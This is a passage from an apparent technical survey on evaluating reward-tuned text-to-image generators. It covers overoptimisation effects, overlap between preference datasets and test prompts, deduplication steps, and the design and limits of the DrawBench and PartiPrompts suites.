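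Choosing a checkpoint by reward causes a different problem, which new prompts don't solve. Kim and colleagues counted how many of each checkpoint's images had a higher reward than the base model's images, and kept the earliest checkpoint where this count peaked. They therefore used the reward both to train the model and to decide when to stop. In the earlier bakery example, this rule would choose the heavily tuned version whose sign hides the shop, even on new shop-sign prompts. To avoid that, someone has to look at images from several checkpoints.

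This also complicates Kim and colleagues' comparison between rewards. They point out that a better reward helps both as a tuning target and in choosing a checkpoint. But when one tuned model beats another, the result doesn't show how much each use contributed.

Choosing other settings by their test scores can introduce the same bias. For one of their tuning methods, Kim and colleagues tried five penalty strengths and kept the one that improved results the most. Liu and colleagues instead adjusted the penalty to keep the distance from the base model small and nearly constant. That criterion doesn't depend directly on a test score, so it reduces the risk of this bias.

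Even the mix of tuning prompts can exaggerate a gain. Liu and colleagues deliberately used more prompts for skills the base model lacked. Out of every 17 prompts, seven concerned position, five counting and three the colours of two objects, with one each for a single object's colour and for pairs of objects. None asked only for a single object, which the base model could already draw. This mix is sensible for training, but testing on it would be misleading. If the published accuracy for each skill also holds on this mix, the base model would score about 0.43 and the tuned model about 0.95, a gain of 52 points, compared with 32 on GenEval's evenly weighted average.

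### Damage that people can see on the tuning prompts

Kim and colleagues' human study is the best evidence that tuning prompts don't always hide the damage from overoptimisation. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 prompts, ten from each part of TIA2. Three annotators then judged 60 sets of four images, two sets per prompt. Kim and colleagues don't say outright that the evaluation used the tuning prompts, but 30 prompts with two sets each come to exactly 60.

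The reward was their own, TextNorm, which tries to make an existing reward model less overconfident. It compares the score for the real prompt with scores for similar but wrong prompts:

TextNorm = exp(r₀/τ) / [exp(r₀/τ) + Σ exp(rᵢ/τ)]

In this formula, r₀ is the reward for the real prompt, each rᵢ is the reward for a wrong prompt, and τ controls how much small differences count. One sample image got an ImageReward score of 0.377 for its real prompt, "a deer and an orange", but 1.097 for "a deer". With "a deer" and three other wrong prompts, and τ set to 1 for illustration, its TextNorm score is 0.20. Another image scored 1.750 for the real prompt and less for all four wrong ones, and its TextNorm score is 0.36. The final reward combined ImageReward and PickScore, both adjusted this way.

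Annotators saw better alignment but worse image quality after policy-gradient tuning on TextNorm, and they were almost certainly judging images made from the tuning prompts. Kim and colleagues suspect that the reward caused the drop in quality. They had adjusted TextNorm's settings using TIA2's labels, and the people who made those labels had been told to consider alignment first. With the same prompts and reward, a gentler method that trains the generator on its own best images improved alignment and left quality about the same.

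Thirty prompts is a small sample, and annotators compared the TextNorm models with the base model and with models tuned on ImageReward and PickScore. Kim and colleagues show the damage from those two rewards in sample images, but don't report how annotators rated the models tuned on them against the base model.

Zhang and colleagues' pictures also show problems that are easy to see on prompts that appear to come from the tuning set. One existing method drew every animal in the same painting style. Another produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish".

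Good effects can also spread beyond the tuning prompts, as Wan and colleagues' gain on unseen kinds of object shows. Liu and colleagues tuned a generator to draw two, three or four objects and tested it on five or six, and accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Although the tuned model still failed more than half the time, and an object detector checked the images in both experiments, the results show that tuning can improve a model on prompts it wasn't tuned on.

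### Which failures the tuning prompts hide

Whether tuning prompts reveal a failure depends mostly on whether it affects something that those prompts ask for, or that raters judge anyway.

| Failure | On the tuning prompts | A prompt that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Garish colours or flat textures in every image | Visible if raters judge fidelity | Almost any |
| Nearly identical images from different seeds | Visible if raters see several images per prompt | Almost any |
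| A new habit that suits the tuning prompts, such as grass behind every animal | Easy to miss | "A dog on the moon" |
| Loss of a skill that the tuning prompts never use | Hidden | One that needs the skill, such as a request for a watercolour |
| A gain that depends on the prompts' wording | Looks like a full gain | A paraphrase |

The evidence is strongest for the failures in the first two rows. Kim and colleagues' annotators saw a loss of quality. Liu and colleagues found that tuning on PickScore without a penalty made different seeds produce almost the same picture, while the automatic quality scores stayed high. A study with one image per prompt would miss that loss of variety on both training prompts and new ones.

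A tendency that suits the tuning prompts is harder to catch. If Zhang and colleagues had tuned only on rabbits, deer and horses, the grass would have looked natural in every image, and raters might even have preferred it to a plain background. In a picture of a dog on the moon, the same grass would look wrong, and a rater would count it as an alignment failure.

There is less direct evidence for lost skills. Liu and colleagues tested their GenEval-tuned model on T2I-CompBench++, and its texture score fell from 0.734 to 0.724 while its scores for colour, shape and position rose. GenEval's prompts don't ask for particular textures, so the drop is consistent with a lost skill, but a change of 0.01 could easily be chance. They also acknowledge that reward hacking still occurs for certain prompts even with the penalty, and an average over a whole prompt set can hide such cases. To find them, a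 developer needs prompts that require something the tuning set left out, and raters who assess qualities the reward didn't measure.

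## Overlap between preference datasets and evaluation prompts

Researchers often test tuned image generators on published prompt lists, some of which come from the datasets used to train the reward models. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, tuned two generators on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. They tested the generators on Pick-a-Pic's test split, on prompts from HPD v2, the dataset used to train HPSv2, and on PartiPrompts, a suite of about 1,600 prompts on many subjects. *BalancedDPO* (2025) uses the same three sources, and *FestDPO* (2026) uses Pick-a-Pic's test split and 500 of the PartiPrompts. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also tuned on Pick-a-Pic and tested on PartiPrompts and HPD v2.

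Good results on three prompt lists are more convincing than good results on one, but only if the lists are reasonably independent of each other and of the reward.

### Where the prompts came from

| Preference dataset | Source of the prompts | Number of prompts | Official test split | Use in testing tuned generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, version 1 | Users of a web app | 37,523 for training | 500, plus 500 for validation | Hu and colleagues, *BalancedDPO* |
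| ImageRewardDB | DiffusionDB | 8,878 | 466 | Xu and colleagues |
| HPD v2 | DiffusionDB, rewritten by ChatGPT, and photo captions from COCO | About 108,000 | 400, plus a separate benchmark of 3,200 | Hu and colleagues, Jena and colleagues, *BalancedDPO* |

DiffusionDB is a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people wrote for an image generator, with the resulting images. To choose prompts for ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind ImageReward, Xu and colleagues divided DiffusionDB into 100 groups and used a similarity graph to pick 100 varied prompts from each. Annotators found 8,878 of these 10,000 prompts usable. Because prompts were selected separately in each group, two groups could supply almost the same prompt.

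Later descriptions of HPD v2 sometimes wrongly list DrawBench, a suite of 200 test prompts, as a source. Wu and colleagues considered DrawBench but rejected it because it was too small. They took all their prompts from COCO and DiffusionDB, with separate sets for training the reward model, testing it and benchmarking generators. They also published HPSv2 scores for DrawBench "for reference", which may have caused the confusion.

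The phrase "HPD v2 test prompts" is ambiguous too. The official test split has 400 prompts, which come with human choices between images and are for measuring the reward model's accuracy. The benchmark has 3,200 prompts for comparing generators, with 800 each for animation, concept art, painting and photos. Jena and colleagues mention these four styles, so they probably used the benchmark. The difference matters because Wu and colleagues chose HPSv2's training settings to maximise accuracy on the 400 test prompts, so those prompts influenced the reward model, and its 83.3% accuracy on them is probably slightly too high.

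Pick-a-Pic has changed over time. According to *FestDPO*, version 2 has 58,960 prompts. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on 37,523 Pick-a-Pic prompts, while Jena and colleagues tuned on 50,000, probably because they used a later version or counted repeated prompts separately. Researchers who claim that a prompt is held out from Pick-a-Pic should specify the version.

### Four kinds of overlap

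Identical prompts are the easiest kind of overlap to rule out. Kirstain and colleagues removed every training example that shared a prompt with the validation or test split. Xu and colleagues also divided their data by prompt. Wu and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates when they describe how they collected HPD v2's prompts. Splitting a dataset by prompt doesn't prevent the same prompt from appearing in another dataset. For example, users of the Pick-a-Pic app could have pasted in prompts from PartiPrompts, which was already public.

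An exact-match rule can miss near-duplicates. The Pick-a-Pic app let people edit a prompt and generate new images, so someone might have tried "a fox in the snow" and then "a fox in the snow, 8k". The first could be in the training set while the second is in the test split. COCO has the same problem because it has several captions for each photo. Kirstain and colleagues include "A woman wearing a net on her head cutting a cake" and "there is a woman that is cutting a white cake" among their examples, and the two may well describe the same picture.

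Datasets that share a source can overlap even when their prompts look different. ImageRewardDB and HPD v2 both draw on DiffusionDB, but only HPD v2 used ChatGPT to rewrite the prompts. One original prompt includes "queen goddess isis", followed by a list of artists and painting styles. The rewritten version is "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis." The two share only the words "goddess" and "Isis", so a search for shared phrases would miss the connection.

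A shared source also leaves the same gaps in the training and test data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DiffusionDB neglects some topics, such as logos and graphic design, so preference data and test sets built from its prompts will both contain few examples of logos. People and art account for 65% of the prompts in ImageRewardDB, so even a perfectly deduplicated test split from the same source would probably provide little evidence about performance on vehicles or plants.

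Finally, training and test prompts can come from the same people. Kirstain and colleagues chose each validation and test prompt from a different user, which stops one prolific user from dominating the test, but those users' other prompts can still be in the training set. If one user mostly asks for teddy bears, PickScore may have learned that user's taste in teddy bears during training, before being tested on their prompt.

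Pick-a-Pic's anonymous user identifiers allow a stricter split, in which all of a user's prompts go to either training or testing. A test of a general reward model should use this split. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the identifiers to select the 631 users with the most comparisons and holds out 50 comparisons from each. It keeps the same users in training and testing because it predicts individual taste. Overlap in users matters less when new raters judge the images, since the original users then influence the prompts but not the ratings.

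### Held out for the generator, familiar to the reward model

The test split of a preference dataset measures how well a reward model predicts human choices, so its makers sensibly draw it from the same pool as the training data. A developer who tunes a generator on the training prompts can then evaluate it on the test prompts and truthfully call them held out. But the reward model has learned from thousands of similar requests, so the evaluation uses prompts on which its scores should be most reliable. This case belongs in the cell for prompts near both sets in the earlier two-by-two table.

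Published accuracy figures suggest that reward models have an advantage on their own data. The Pick-a-Pic results below come from Kirstain and colleagues, and the others from Wu and colleagues.

| Reward model | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageRewardDB test | HPD v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| HPSv2 | – | 65.7% | 83.3% |

PickScore beats ImageReward by 9.4 points on Pick-a-Pic but loses to it by 2.2 points on ImageRewardDB. HPSv2 narrowly beats ImageReward on ImageReward's own test, perhaps because HPSv2 was also trained on DiffusionDB prompts and had several times as many human choices. Percentages in different columns aren't comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and only the Pick-a-Pic test gives half points for ties.

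The advantage may not come mainly from the prompts, since a test split also shares its training set's annotators, instructions and image generators. In Kim and colleagues' TIA2 results, where the same people labelled every kind of prompt, there was little sign that closeness to the preference data was decisive.

Success on a test split doesn't show that a reward model works on other kinds of prompts. In Kirstain and colleagues' study, for example, raters preferred the images PickScore selected, but they saw images for 100 prompts from the Pick-a-Pic test split. Their choices show that PickScore is useful for requests like those it learned from.

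Hu and colleagues provide a rough comparison across prompt lists. During tuning, they generated eight images for each prompt, ranked them using five automatic scores, and trained the generator to favour the image with the best average rank over the one with the worst. They used the same five scores to evaluate the final model. The table shows how often the tuned version of SDXL, an image generator, scored higher than the original.

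| Test prompts | Average win rate over five scores | Win rate on CLIP alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic test split | 77.7% | 55.1% |
| HPD v2 | 77.3% | 50.7% |
| PartiPrompts | 77.0% | 45.8% |

CLIP, which most directly measures the match between image and prompt, favoured the tuned SDXL model on Pick-a-Pic but the original on PartiPrompts. The average hardly changes, so on its own it would suggest that the gain carries over well. For the smaller generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CLIP win rate was about 60% on the first two lists and 55% on PartiPrompts. SDXL's average CLIP score on PartiPrompts still rose slightly, so the losses were probably small. PartiPrompts may also be harder, and CLIP is a crude measure of alignment. These results don't prove that tuning harmed alignment, but they would be a good reason to ask people about alignment on PartiPrompts. A test on Pick-a-Pic alone would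 not have revealed the possible problem.

A prompt set can be closer to one reward model's preference data than to another's. Jena and colleagues tuned some models on PickScore and others on HPSv2, using Pick-a-Pic prompts for both. The HPD v2 prompts were therefore outside the tuning data for all of these models, but they were closest to the preference data behind HPSv2. If people compared each tuned model with its base model on HPD v2 and PartiPrompts, the results could show whether this similarity matters. The study's 36 participants instead compared outputs from a tuned model with and without a method for preserving variety.

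### Counting the duplicates

The papers that introduced these datasets don't appear to report how many prompts the datasets share. Xu and colleagues come closest by plotting the training prompts for ImageReward and PickScore so that similar prompts lie near each other. They conclude that their own prompts are slightly more evenly spread. The plot can't show how many prompts are duplicates, so a study that relies on these lists should count the duplicates.

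1. Obtain the exact prompt lists for the reward model's preference data, the generator's tuning data and the planned test, and record their versions. Include any validation or test prompts that influenced the reward model's settings.
2. Reduce each list to unique prompts, but keep a count of repeats. Wu and colleagues report that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples use prompts that occur more than 50 times, though these make up only 4.7% of its unique prompts. A test prompt that matches one of them has had far more exposure than one that matches a prompt used once.
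3. Put everything in lower case, remove punctuation and extra spaces, and count the exact matches.
4. Remove stock phrases such as "8k" and "highly detailed" and count again. About 28.5% of DiffusionDB prompts contain "artstation", the name of an art website, which can make unrelated prompts look alike. For comparisons with HPD v2, it also helps to rewrite the other list with the instruction that Wu and colleagues gave to ChatGPT. Keep the originals, because a phrase such as "oil painting" may be a real part of the request.
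5. List the closest training prompts for each test prompt and have a person check them, as described earlier. For 500 test prompts and all 37,523 Pick-a-Pic training prompts, this takes about 19 million comparisons, which is easy for a computer.
6. Use any available identifiers to find COCO captions of the same photo and Pick-a-Pic prompts by the same user.
7. Report the count for each kind of overlap separately, and repeat the human-rating analysis without the overlapping prompts.

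The last step is to compare results on prompts with and without near-duplicates in the tuning data, to see whether the overlap matters. Suppose a tuned model's win rate minus its loss rate is +10 percentage points on 500 prompts, 60 of which have near-duplicates. If the margin on those 60 is +30, the margin on the other 440 is still about +7, so the overlap inflated the overall gain by about 3 points.

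Taking training and test prompts from the same source doesn't always inflate a result. Xu and colleagues used ReFL to tune a model on DiffusionDB prompts and tested it on 466 others from DiffusionDB, probably the test split of ImageRewardDB, which has the same number of prompts. The tuned model's win rate was 58.8% on those prompts and 58.5% on 90 difficult prompts from outside DiffusionDB. RAFT's win rate differed more between the two sets, so the effect of a shared source seems to depend on the tuning method and is worth measuring each time.

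### Private and newly written prompts

A private prompt list prevents developers from tuning on it, deliberately or by accident, but it doesn't make the prompts unfamiliar to the reward model. A private prompt such as "portrait of an elven queen, highly detailed" is still typical of DiffusionDB. A better approach is to recruit writers who had no part in the existing datasets and ask them to write prompts for pictures they need, such as a shop logo or a diagram for a lesson.

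Keeping the prompt list secret makes a study harder to check, because outsiders can't see whether the prompts are ambiguous or repetitive. Researchers can publish the list after the study and write a new one for the next. If they test a commercial generator over the internet, its operator receives the prompts, so the list is no longer fully private after the first use.

Evaluation prompts written after the reward model was trained cannot have been copied into its preference data, although a writer can still reinvent a common prompt by chance. Ruling out copying into the tuning data as well requires prompts written after the tuning run. The relevant date is when a prompt was written, not when a suite containing it was published. Prompts about recent events or products are the most clearly new, but the base model's training data may not cover those subjects either.

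### Freshly generated prompts

Software can also produce new prompts for every test. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks 14,845 long image descriptions into parts, such as subjects, surroundings, lighting and camera angles. The system draws a new combination of parts, and a language model turns it into a natural prompt. Prompts for testing alignment also include a requirement that a judge can check, such as a count, a spatial relation or a piece of text. Prompts for testing image quality are simpler, so that a difficult request doesn't distract from how the image looks. Each purpose has about a trillion possible combinations, too many for a developer to memorise.

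To show why fresh prompts help, Wang and colleagues generated four sets of 500 prompts. They tried 26 combinations of sampling settings for the generator SD3.5 Medium on the first set, then tested the best one on the other three. According to one automatic evaluator, that combination ranked 23rd, 21st and 22nd out of 26 on those sets. On two of them it kept about 14% of its original gain over the default settings, and on the third it did worse than the default. For a second generator, FLUX.2-klein-4B, the chosen settings still ranked between third and sixth out of 24, but they gave no real gain over the default.

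This result is a clear reason not to choose settings on a fixed list of prompts and then report the score on that same list. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of prompt, since all four sets came from the same system. Luck in choosing the winner doesn't fully explain the result, because luck alone would typically leave the chosen settings near the middle of the ranking on new prompts, and they ranked near the bottom. The experiment changed only sampling settings, so it doesn't show whether new prompts expose damage from reward tuning.

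A developer could use the same system to generate tuning prompts, with its checklists as the reward. New prompts from the system would then be held out but not out of distribution. The source descriptions also appear to be of ordinary photos, while Kirstain and colleagues argue that people mainly use image generators for fiction, which a camera can't capture. Recombining parts of the descriptions can produce strange scenes, but it won't add many fictional subjects, such as dragons, if the descriptions contain none.

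DynT2I-Eval also relies on automatic evaluators for alignment, image quality and aesthetics. Wang and colleagues had people judge 450 of the comparisons, with ties allowed, and their labels exactly matched the evaluators' decisions 81% of the time. Agreement was highest for alignment (85%) and lowest for aesthetics (76%). It's unclear whether the annotators could see the automatic decisions, which might have raised agreement. Wang and colleagues say that human evaluation remains important.

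A human study can use fresh prompts without the automatic evaluators. Once tuning has finished, researchers can generate a few hundred prompts and, before looking at images from either model, discard any that make no sense. They can then ask people to compare the base and tuned models on the rest.

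## DrawBench and PartiPrompts

DrawBench (200 prompts) and PartiPrompts (about 1,600) are fixed lists of English prompts from two teams at Google Research. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) used DrawBench to compare the team's generator, Imagen, with its rivals. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu et al., 2022) introduced PartiPrompts to probe the limits of the other team's generator, Parti. Both teams found captions from COCO, the usual test set at the time, too limited. Neither team designed its list to detect damage from reward tuning, so using the lists for that purpose takes some care.

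### What DrawBench contains

The counts in this table come from a copy of the list on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets.

| Category | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Colors | 25 | "A black apple and a green backpack." |
| Conflicting | 10 | "A horse riding an astronaut." |
| Counting | 19 | "Two cats and three dogs sitting on the grass." |
| DALL-E | 20 | "A cross-section view of a brain." |
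| Descriptions | 20 | "A connection point by which firefighters can tap into a water supply." |
| Gary Marcus et al. | 10 | "A pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring." |
| Misspellings | 10 | "Rbefraigerator." |
| Positional | 20 | "A giraffe underneath a microwave." |
| Rare Words | 7 | "Matutinal." |
| Reddit | 38 | "A medieval painting of the wifi not working." |
| Text | 21 | "A storefront with 'Deep Learning' written on it." |

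The DALL-E prompts come from the paper on DALL-E, an earlier generator, and the Reddit prompts come from a forum about its successor, DALL-E 2. The Gary Marcus prompts are ones he and two co-authors used in an early analysis of DALL-E 2. The Descriptions prompts are dictionary-style definitions that don't name the thing they define, such as the fire hydrant in the example.

Many DrawBench prompts are near copies of others in their category, so a category with 20 prompts is a smaller test than 20 varied prompts would be. The 85 prompts on colours, counting, position and text follow about 11 sentence patterns. Every counting prompt is for cars, dogs or cats, with at most five of each. The 21 text prompts combine seven phrases with three settings (a storefront, a sign and fireworks over New York), so a generator that can't spell "NeurIPS" fails three of them.

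Some of these categories are also close to common tuning prompts. GenEval's detector checks colours, counts and positions, which account for 64 of DrawBench's 200 prompts. For a generator tuned on the GenEval reward, about a third of DrawBench tests the same skills in slightly different words, so it would be misleading to call the whole set out of distribution. Results for those 64 prompts should be reported separately from results for the other 136. Some of the Reddit prompts resemble preference data instead, with phrases such as "highly detailed, studio lighting".

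### How raters compared models on DrawBench

Saharia and colleagues showed raters a prompt with two sets of eight randomly sampled images, one set from each model. Raters chose which set was of higher quality and which better represented the caption, and could answer that they were indifferent. Each category had its own 25 raters, for a total of 275.

The researchers didn't remove unreliable raters, partly to save time and partly because they considered the task straightforward. In a separate study on COCO, however, they kept only raters who answered at least 80% of the control questions correctly. Careless answers usually pull a comparison towards a tie, which makes a modest decline harder to detect.

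Showing eight images at once helps in testing tuned generators because raters can see whether different seeds give almost the same picture. But neither question is about variety. A rater might reward eight similar, attractive images for their consistency, so researchers studying diversity collapse should add a third question about variety. Raters also have to decide for themselves how to judge a mixed set, such as six good images and two terrible ones.

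The overall result combines answers from all categories. If every rater judged every prompt in their category, the Reddit prompts would supply 19% of the answers and the rare-word prompts 3.5%. A tuned model could fail badly on rare words without much effect on the overall result.

People often cite a comparison by Saharia and colleagues as a reason to prefer harder prompts. They trained two versions of Imagen with different text encoders, the part of the generator that processes the prompt. On COCO, the two versions had similar automatic scores for image quality and match to the caption. On DrawBench, human raters preferred the version with the larger encoder, T5-XXL, in all 11 categories. This is suggestive, but both the prompts and the measure changed, as they did in the Flow-GRPO experiments, so human raters might have preferred the same version on COCO too.

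### What PartiPrompts contains

Every prompt in PartiPrompts is labeled with a category for its subject and a challenge for what makes it difficult. For example, "7 dogs sitting around a poker table, two of which are turning away" has the category Animals and the challenge Quantity. The 12 categories are Abstract, Animals, Artifacts, Arts, Food & Beverage, Illustrations, Indoor Scenes, Outdoor Scenes, People, Produce & Plants, Vehicles and World Knowledge. They differ in size, and Abstract has only 46 prompts.

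Yu and colleagues also group the 11 challenges into three levels of difficulty, each with roughly a third of the prompts.

| Level | Challenge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Basic | "a rabbit" |
| Standard | Simple Detail | "a horse in a field of flowers" |
| Intermediate | Fine-grained Detail | "a bamboo ladder propped up against an oak tree" |
| Intermediate | Style & Format | "a horse in a field in Minecraft style" |
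| Challenging | Complex | A 67-word description of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* |
| Challenging | Imagination | "a toaster shaking hands with a microwave" |
| Challenging | Linguistic Structures | "The horse raced past the barn fell" |
| Challenging | Perspective | "the back of a violin" |
| Challenging | Properties & Positioning | "a large yellow sphere behind a small purple pyramid" |
| Challenging | Quantity | "ten red apples" |
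| Challenging | Writing & Symbols | A green sign that says "Very Deep Learning" |

The seven hardest challenges contain about 530 prompts in total, an average of about 76 each, which is three or four times the size of a typical DrawBench category.

Each prompt in PartiPrompts has only one category and one challenge, even when several could apply. Yu and colleagues chose between them using rules, such as usually putting prompts with a proper noun under World Knowledge and always putting prompts about people under People. Selecting prompts by category or challenge can therefore miss relevant ones. For example, one prompt asks for a 2×2 set of emoji icons of dogs with four different expressions, all wearing blue turtlenecks. It tests counting, expressions and colour, but at most one of these can be its challenge label.

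About 7% of the prompts in PartiPrompts come from earlier papers on image generators, and the Parti team wrote the rest. Some are variants of one idea, such as a raccoon in formal clothes painted in the styles of Rembrandt, Hokusai and several others. PartiPrompts also overlaps with DrawBench. Both include a prompt for a donkey and an octopus in a tug-of-war, with the donkey holding the rope in its mouth and a cat jumping over the rope.

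### How raters compared models on PartiPrompts

Yu and colleagues showed annotators one image from each of two models and asked which was more realistic and which matched the prompt better. Five annotators judged each pair, and the model with at least three votes won the pair. The largest version of Parti, with 20 billion parameters, won 62.7% of pairs against the 3-billion-parameter version on match to the prompt and 56.8% on realism.

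Deciding each pair by majority vote makes differences between models look larger. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of choosing model A, A will win about 68% of pairs decided by five votes. Majority-vote win rates therefore shouldn't be compared directly with win rates based on individual votes.

Parti generated 16 images for each prompt and a separate model chose the one that seemed to match the prompt best, so the images weren't random samples either. This best-of-N selection would be a poor way to look for damage from tuning, since the other 15 images could be much worse. It could also favour the base model if tuning makes images less varied, because choosing the best of 16 helps less when they look nearly the same.

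Yu and colleagues also compared Parti with a search system that returned the closest image from the training data. The table shows how often Parti won.

| Prompts | Realism | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 45.2% | 55.2% |
| PartiPrompts | 63.2% | 75.9% |

The judging method was the same, so this is good evidence that the choice of prompts can reverse the result of a human evaluation. The realism figures are odd, though, because the search system returned real images both times. It often had nothing suitable for the stranger prompts, so annotators may have marked images down for realism when they showed the wrong thing. If so, better alignment in a tuned generator could raise its fidelity ratings and hide a loss of fidelity.

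### What the two suites can reveal about tuning

Both lists have prompts that suit the known side effects of reward tuning, although the relevant ones are scattered across categories.

Some prompts expose habits that were harmless on the tuning prompts. If a generator has learned to put sunlit grass behind every animal, DrawBench's "A shark in the desert" or "An elephant under the sea" should make that obvious. DrawBench's firework prompts could expose a habit learned from a text-recognition reward, since a generator that writes oversized letters, as on the bakery sign, might cover the New York skyline with them.

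PartiPrompts is better for finding styles that a generator has lost in tuning. A preference reward may push every image towards the same polished look, and a generator tuned that way will do poorly on "a crayon drawing of a space elevator". Prompts such as "a marina without any boats in it" test whether the generator adds objects that the prompt excludes. Some tuned generators also add people nobody requested. To measure this, a study could leave out the prompts labelled People and have raters count the people in images for the rest.

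Very simple prompts such as "A rabbit" are worth keeping because they leave the style, background and lighting open, which shows what a generator does by default. Most base models should also be able to generate a rabbit competently, which leaves plenty of room to detect a decline. However, raters may prefer a more dramatic rabbit, and a preference vote would then count the change as an improvement.

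Five of DrawBench's misspelled prompts are garbled copies of prompts in its Descriptions category, so the same request appears with and without errors. If a tuned generator beats its base model on the clean versions but loses on the garbled ones, tuning may have made it less robust to unusual text. Five pairs are too few to establish that, but evaluators can create more by garbling other prompts in the same way.

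### Prompts with no agreed picture

Saharia and colleagues included misspellings to test whether a generator can work out the intended meaning, so the correct image for "Rbefraigerator." is presumably a refrigerator. A rater who doesn't know this might prefer a picture of the misspelled word on a sign, or a surreal machine. Rare words cause a similar problem. A rater who looks up "octothorpe" will know to expect the # symbol, but "matutinal" means "of the morning" and could describe almost any scene at dawn.

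PartiPrompts has abstract prompts such as "fairness" and "300", and deliberately difficult sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which means that the horse someone raced past the barn fell. A rater who misreads this sentence may mark down the only correct image.

These prompts probably add more noise than bias to a comparison between a tuned model and its own base model, because both get the same confusing request. Giving raters the intended meaning would remove some of the noise. For prompts with no single meaning, such as "fairness", it makes more sense to ask raters only about fidelity.

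### Language, length and public exposure

Both suites are only in English, so they can't show whether tuning made a generator worse at handling prompts in other languages. Most of the prompts are also short. DrawBench's range from 10 to 303 characters, according to Hugging Face's description of the dataset. PartiPrompts has some longer ones, but even its 67-word description of *Starry Night* is only 92 tokens in Parti, well below the 128 tokens at which some evaluations truncate prompts.

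DrawBench and PartiPrompts have been public since 2022, and other datasets have copied prompts from them. Hugging Face's *Text to Image*, for example, reuses many DrawBench prompts. Papers and websites also show images that earlier generators made from these prompts, and newer generators may have trained on some of those images.

This exposure is most serious when comparing generators from different developers, since one may have been trained on far more of the material than the other. A base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining data, so exposure during pretraining gives neither a direct advantage, though it might make the prompts easier for both. A developer could still have put the prompts in the tuning set or used them to choose settings.

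### How a subset changes the test

Human studies often use only part of PartiPrompts because 1,600 prompts are expensive to rate. In *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, Sauer, Boesel and colleagues (2024) left out the Basic prompts, many of which are single words, to focus on more complex ones. They report taking every fourth remaining prompt, for a total of 128.

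Those numbers are inconsistent. Basic and Simple Detail together make up about a third of the suite, so removing Basic should leave at least 1,067 prompts, and a quarter of that is 267. The actual selection was closer to one prompt in eight, or fewer. "A 128-prompt subset of PartiPrompts" would not be a sufficient description by itself, but Sauer and colleagues published the full list, so others can use exactly the same prompts.

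Some prompts on the list are simple, such as "A green heart" and "a black baseball hat". Others are near repeats, such as two for a bloody mary cocktail and two for pairs of coffees with latte art. Small groups of prompts have few left in the subset. The Abstract category seems to drop from 46 prompts to one or two, and only seven prompts in the whole subset ask for something to be missing, such as "a harp without any strings".

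Dropping the simple prompts can also change which model wins. In Yu and colleagues' study, the larger Parti model produced more realistic images than the smaller one for every challenge except Basic, where it may have been slightly worse, so leaving out Basic would have made the larger model look better.

Suppose that 300 of the 1,600 prompts are Basic, and that a tuned generator wins 40% of comparisons on those and 60% on the other 1,300. Excluding the Basic prompts raises its overall win rate by only four points, from 56% to 60%, but hides a clear loss on simple requests.

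### Human win rates for tuned generators

Sauer and colleagues used their subset to test Diffusion-DPO, a preference-tuning method from 2023. It trains a generator directly on pairs of images in which one was preferred, so it doesn't need a separate reward model. Strictly speaking, this is preference tuning rather than reward tuning, but the aim is the same.

The generators in this test were distilled, meaning they had learned to produce in one step what a slower model produces in many. Evaluators had to choose between samples from a version with preference tuning and a version without it. They chose the tuned version 56% of the time. Sauer and colleagues don't say whether this figure is for image quality, match to the prompt or both.

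The result favours the tuned version but doesn't rule out a tie. Each prompt appeared about four times per question, which gives roughly 512 judgements. If these were all independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 60%. But people judging images for the same prompt tend to agree. If they always agreed, there would effectively be only 128 judgements, and the interval would widen to about 47% to 65%. The actual width is somewhere between these two. The result also isn't broken down by challenge, so a gain on one kind of prompt could have hidden a loss on another.

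The prompts weren't fully held out either, because Sauer and colleagues had already compared training settings using an automatic alignment score on all of DrawBench and PartiPrompts. This probably had little effect on the 56%, since both versions used the same basic method, but it could have given their generator an advantage in comparisons with other developers' models.

In one of those other comparisons, Sauer and colleagues tested their final fast generator, SD3-Turbo, against the slower model it was distilled from. Evaluators found SD3-Turbo's image quality about equal but its match to the prompt slightly worse, which shows the value of asking about the two separately. The researchers also observed merged objects, spatial mistakes and ignored negations in SD3-Turbo's images. Although the decline came from distillation rather than reward tuning, a study of a reward-tuned generator needs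 to detect the same sort of loss.

### DrawBench with automatic metrics

Recent reinforcement-learning papers mostly use DrawBench differently, to check for side effects that the reward didn't measure. They tune a generator on one task, then generate images from DrawBench's prompts and score them automatically. Liu and colleagues did this for Flow-GRPO with five metrics.

Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Flow-Map GRPO*, also report five DrawBench metrics for few-step generators they tuned on text recognition, PickScore and GenEval. When they tried a different way of adding randomness during training, the text-recognition reward rose only a little, all five DrawBench metrics fell, and images produced during training had visible flaws.

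Good scores are harder to interpret. PickScore on DrawBench, for example, is not an independent check on a generator tuned on PickScore. Switching to another preference model only partly solves this. A developer might tune on ImageReward and check with HPSv2, but both models draw on DiffusionDB prompts and may reward the same oversaturated colours.

None of these evaluations is a human study, although DrawBench was introduced for human evaluation. A team that scores its images automatically has already done part of the work for a human study by generating them. The original design uses eight images per prompt from each model, or 3,200 for a tuned generator and its base model. Raters would see them as 200 pairs of sets, one pair per prompt.

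## Prompt suites tagged by skill

A tuned generator can win a human study overall and still be much worse than its base model on a minority of the prompts. To help researchers find such losses, several newer suites tag their prompts with the skills they require, such as counting or negation. Researchers can then analyse the results for each skill separately.

### How an average hides a loss

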